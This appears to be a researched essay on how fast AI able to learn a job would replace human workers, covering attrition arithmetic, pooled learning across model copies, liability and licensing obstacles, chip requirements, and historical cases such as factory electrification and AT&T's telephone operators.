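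Immigrants also have a legal status that AI lacks, which lets them sign contracts, open bank accounts and be held liable in court for their mistakes. A country normally absorbs them gradually, through employers who already know how to hire people. The comparison is more convincing for a firm that adds one AI worker to an existing team than for an economy that adds a hundred million.

Even excellent AI can be slow to replace a firm's staff if the firm gives it every vacancy but dismisses no one. If 15% of the remaining human staff leave each year, AI holds half the jobs after 4.3 years and 90% after 14. If 30% leave each year, it takes 1.9 and 6.5 years. Dismissals would speed this up, and so would competition from new firms that never hired people for the work.

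Replacement can happen overnight when one buyer makes the decision and a mistake would do little harm. The owner of the website Gwern.net describes asking artists what they would charge for decorative capital letters, then dropping the idea the night image generators became good enough. He never had to work out how artists and AI could share the task. A hospital would have much more to settle before replacing a pharmacist with AI.

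### What copies could learn from each other

Patel expects the effects to go beyond replacing workers one at a time. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he described a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", in which AI improves by doing many jobs and combining what it learns from them. The process would work as follows:

1. A developer places copies of one model in many different jobs.
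2. Each copy learns from its own work, through notes or changes to its weights.
3. The developer collects what the copies have learned and trains a shared model on it.
4. New copies of the shared model begin with that knowledge, so they can take on more jobs and gather more experience.

Patel credits the researcher Beren Millidge with one version of this idea. Specialised agents would do jobs, and the developer would periodically train a central "hive mind" model to reproduce what they had learned. Ten thousand copies working as bookkeepers would accumulate 833 years of experience in a month, or about twenty human careers. Patel thinks such a system could become superintelligent quite rapidly, even if its algorithms did not improve any further.

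Much of the agents' experience would be repetitive, however, and the rest would need work before it could be taught. A comment on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* compares using the raw records to giving a schoolchild the lab notebooks of a million graduate students. Scientists turn such notes into papers, then reviews, textbooks and exercises, and someone would have to do the same for the agents' records. AI could do this work, but only if it could tell important lessons from chance results.

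Confidentiality limits what the developer can collect. Suppose the AI clerk at one building firm learns that a supplier gives the firm a secret 12% discount. The firm would forbid the developer to share this because it would help the clerk's copy at a rival firm. Removing names would not help much, because the discount itself is the valuable part. Developers could pool general bookkeeping methods and keep local facts in each customer's own version, but somebody has to decide what counts as general, and separate versions cost more to run.

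Lessons from different workplaces can also conflict. One owner wants the clerk to pay bills on the day they arrive, while another wants to keep the cash until the last permitted day. If the terms allow 30 days, a shared model that averaged the two would pay after about 15 and satisfy neither owner. The model should instead learn that owners differ and that the clerk should find out what each one prefers. Learning this requires a record of which workplace each lesson came from.

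Merging weight changes from different copies of a model is difficult even when the copies have learned the same thing. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by *a* and then by *b*, with both weights starting at 1. Two copies learn that an input of 1 should produce 4. One reaches *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, and the other reaches *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, so both are correct. Averaging their weights produces 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 instead of 4, and adding both sets of changes to the original weights produces 4 × 4 = 16.

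Training the shared model on examples of the copies' work avoids this arithmetic problem, but it requires the records that customers are most likely to keep private. It also takes more computing power, and Greenblatt's point that efficient learning may need a great deal of computation applies here too. Slow feedback would also hold the process back. If the consequences of a decision take six months to appear, ten thousand copies can try ten thousand decisions at once, but the results will still take six months.

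Cursor's Composer already learns from its users' pooled experience, though the gains so far are modest. It does this in coding, where privacy and conflicting preferences matter relatively little. Pooling should help most with knowledge that many workplaces share, but each new copy would still have to learn the local details itself.

### Organisations, liability and licences

The case for delay is based on obstacles that better learning would not remove by itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by AI's abilities. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also mention resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

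In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan describe AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity or the internet. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, that essay argues that each round of AI progress has to wait until the previous one is in wide use. If so, slow adoption would also delay the missing ability, because developers would need experience from real workplaces to build it. People who expect faster progress answer that developers can improve some abilities, such as programming, in the lab, and that these may carry over to other work.

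A drop-in worker would remove only some of these obstacles. A firm would not have to redesign its accounts department around an AI that could learn the department's existing routines, but such an AI would not shorten a clinical trial that has to observe patients for a year. The organisational argument is therefore weakest for office work that a firm can reassign without outside permission, and strongest where a law, a physical process or another organisation limits how fast the work can go.

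Liability is an obstacle even where AI makes fewer mistakes than people. Mowshowitz recalls that accountants at a prestigious firm once left his city taxes off his return. He expects society to hold AI to much higher standards than this, and AI to meet them. But meeting them on average may not satisfy an insurer. Ten thousand copies of one model could all misread the same new tax rule in the same week, so the insurer would have to prepare for many claims at once, instead of the scattered claims that human accountants' mistakes produce.

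Where the law requires a licensed professional, one person can sometimes sign for work that AI has done. This lets firms automate much of the work without waiting for new laws, but the professional's time limits how much they can complete. If an accountant used to spend four hours on each tax return and now spends 30 minutes checking one that AI prepared, the accountant can approve at most 16 in an eight-hour day, up from two. Most jobs in the occupation could therefore disappear even if the law still requires a licensed professional, unless lower prices bring in many more clients.

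These limits can also change. Kapoor and colleagues treat finding a bottleneck as the start of the analysis, and want researchers to ask how institutions could test drugs faster, such as by simulating some of the tests on computers. Very capable AI would increase the pressure for such reforms, because each month of delay would mean a greater loss. It would probably also increase opposition from people whose jobs were at risk.

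### Computing for 100 million AI workers

Even if employers and regulators were willing, AI workers would need chips to run on. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work that they could do remotely. At an average salary of $50,000, 100 million AI workers would do a quarter of it. A rough estimate of the chips they would need takes these assumptions:

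- Each AI worker does the equivalent of a 40-hour week, and the work is spread evenly over all 168 hours of the week.
- A chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, and achieves 20% of this in practice.
- The model uses 200 billion weights for each token, with two operations per weight.
- All the computing goes to doing the work, with none set aside for retraining.

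The number of chips is then

100 million × (40/168) × operations per second for each worker ÷ (0.2 × 10¹⁵)

The remaining assumption is about how much computing an AI worker needs to run. Aschenbrenner supposed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. An AI agent may use far more, because it also has to read files, check results and repeat failed attempts. Erdil expects AI to need at least as much computing as the human brains it replaces, which he estimates at 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain.

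| Computing for each worker | Chips needed | Compared with all Nvidia data-centre chips at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a minute | 80,000 | 2% |
| 10,000 tokens a minute | 8 million | 2 times |
| As much as a human brain | 120 million | 30 times |

The last column uses Erdil's estimate that Nvidia's chips could perform a combined 4 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2024. In the top row, the supply of computing power would hardly slow automation. In the bottom row, even if the stock of chips doubled every year, it would not be large enough until late 2029, and developers and existing users would be competing for the same chips.

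Erdil favours the high estimate because he thinks AI's advantage shrinks as it moves to work that people do well. By his account, computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about a thousand times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at research tasks that require an agent. His figures also suggest that cost alone would not stop employers. In early 2025, AI companies earned about $10,000 a year for each chip of this size. At that price, an AI worker that needed as much computing as a brain would cost about $12,000 a year, much less than the salary. Employers would want many more AI workers than the chips could support, so the price of computing would rise until only better-paid work was worth automating. After a breakthrough in learning, automation would therefore start with high-paid work and spread to lower-paid work as factories produced more chips.

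People disagree about how long such a shortage would last. In the discussion of his essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argued that people or AI would design around scarce components, and that there is plenty of room for solar power. A commenter replied that chips and electricity could still hold back growth, because a major redesign probably involves many steps that must happen in sequence. Better designs could eventually remove the shortage, but a firm that wants an AI clerk this year has to use existing chips.

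### Electric motors in factories

The economist Robert Solow wrote in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026) applies his remark to AI. The economic historian Paul David answered the puzzle about computers in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer* by drawing on the history of electric power.

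Thomas Edison's companies opened central power stations in London and New York in 1882, and usable electric motors became available that decade. Yet in 1899 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. By the early 1920s they supplied slightly more than half. Electrification did not bring a large rise in manufacturing productivity until then, four decades after the first power stations.

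Old factories ran all their machines from one steam engine, through long rotating shafts and belts. The obvious way to electrify was to replace the engine with a large electric motor and keep the shafts and belts, but this drop-in replacement brought limited benefits. The larger gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. That required new equipment and often a new building, which owners were reluctant to pay for while the old factory still worked.

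Removing the technical bottleneck therefore brought no jump in this case. This gives reason to doubt the drop-in argument, since the easiest way to install electric motors was not the one that changed production. But an AI worker could be valuable without any redesign. A factory that replaced its steam engine with a motor still had to buy power and pay the same machine operators, while a firm that replaced a clerk with AI would save most of a salary at once. AI would probably take over existing jobs quickly, with slower and perhaps larger gains following as firms reorganise.

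### Telephone operators

Automating telephone exchanges is a closer parallel to replacing an office worker, because it affected a single occupation. Operators, who connected calls by hand, once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the largest American company for most of the 20th century. Inventors developed a mechanical switch to do this work in the 1880s. According to Conversable Economist's *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024), AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and did not finish replacing the operators until 1978.

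Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain why AT&T took nearly a century to automate telephone switching. The company had built a complex system around its operators, and connecting calls affected almost everything else it did. It had to adapt the business and the switches to each other before it could begin automating. They also find that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets at first, so it spread as the technology improved and service areas grew. They conclude that even a narrow task can be hard to automate if it interacts with many others.

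AT&T replaced operators with machines in over half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940. The change could be abrupt in any one city, because the company switched whole exchanges to the new equipment. It was gradual nationally because automation became worthwhile at different times in different cities, much as jobs differ in their thresholds for automation.

The switch could connect calls but could not learn an operator's other duties. Supporters of the gating argument can therefore say that AT&T lacked a drop-in replacement, and that an AI able to learn the whole job would have spread faster. This is a reasonable reply to the delay caused by those duties, but it doesn't account for the difference between large and small markets, which came from the cost of equipment. Software avoids much of that cost because a small firm can rent the same model as a large one, although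 a chip shortage would bring some of it back.

*Answering the Call of Automation*, by Feigenbaum and Gross, compares cities that automated telephone operation at different times. It finds that automation eliminated most operators' jobs but did not reduce the overall employment of young women who entered the labour market later, because growth in clerical and service jobs made up for the loss. Women who were already operators, however, were more likely ten years later to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work. A drop-in remote worker could make it harder for new jobs to replace the lost ones, because it could also do many of the new clerical jobs.

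### Evidence from employment so far

The Market Monetarist argues that Solow's remark applies again, citing a February 2026 study by economists including Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis. It describes the study as the first representative international study of AI's actual effects on firms. The study uses surveys that central banks sponsored in four countries. A representative survey has the advantage of including firms that never announce what they are doing with AI.

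The reasons companies give for layoffs are a less reliable measure of automation. A firm with falling sales may prefer to blame AI, and a firm that has automated jobs may avoid saying so. A count of layoffs blamed on AI would also miss workers who left and were not replaced, and people firms would have hired without AI. In the attrition example above, AI could take over half of a firm's jobs in two to four years without any layoffs.

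National employment figures add little evidence about the speed of automation, because many things besides AI affect hiring, including demand and borrowing costs. Firms may also move work abroad while automating it.

Even perfect data on AI's effects so far would not show how employers will respond to an AI that learns a job, because slow automation today is consistent with both sides of the argument. Records of individual firms would be more useful once such a system is on sale. If firms that face no licensing rules and have little to reorganise filled most of their vacancies with AI within months, that would support the comparison with immigrants. If even those firms waited years, that would suggest a missing ability was never the main reason for the delay.
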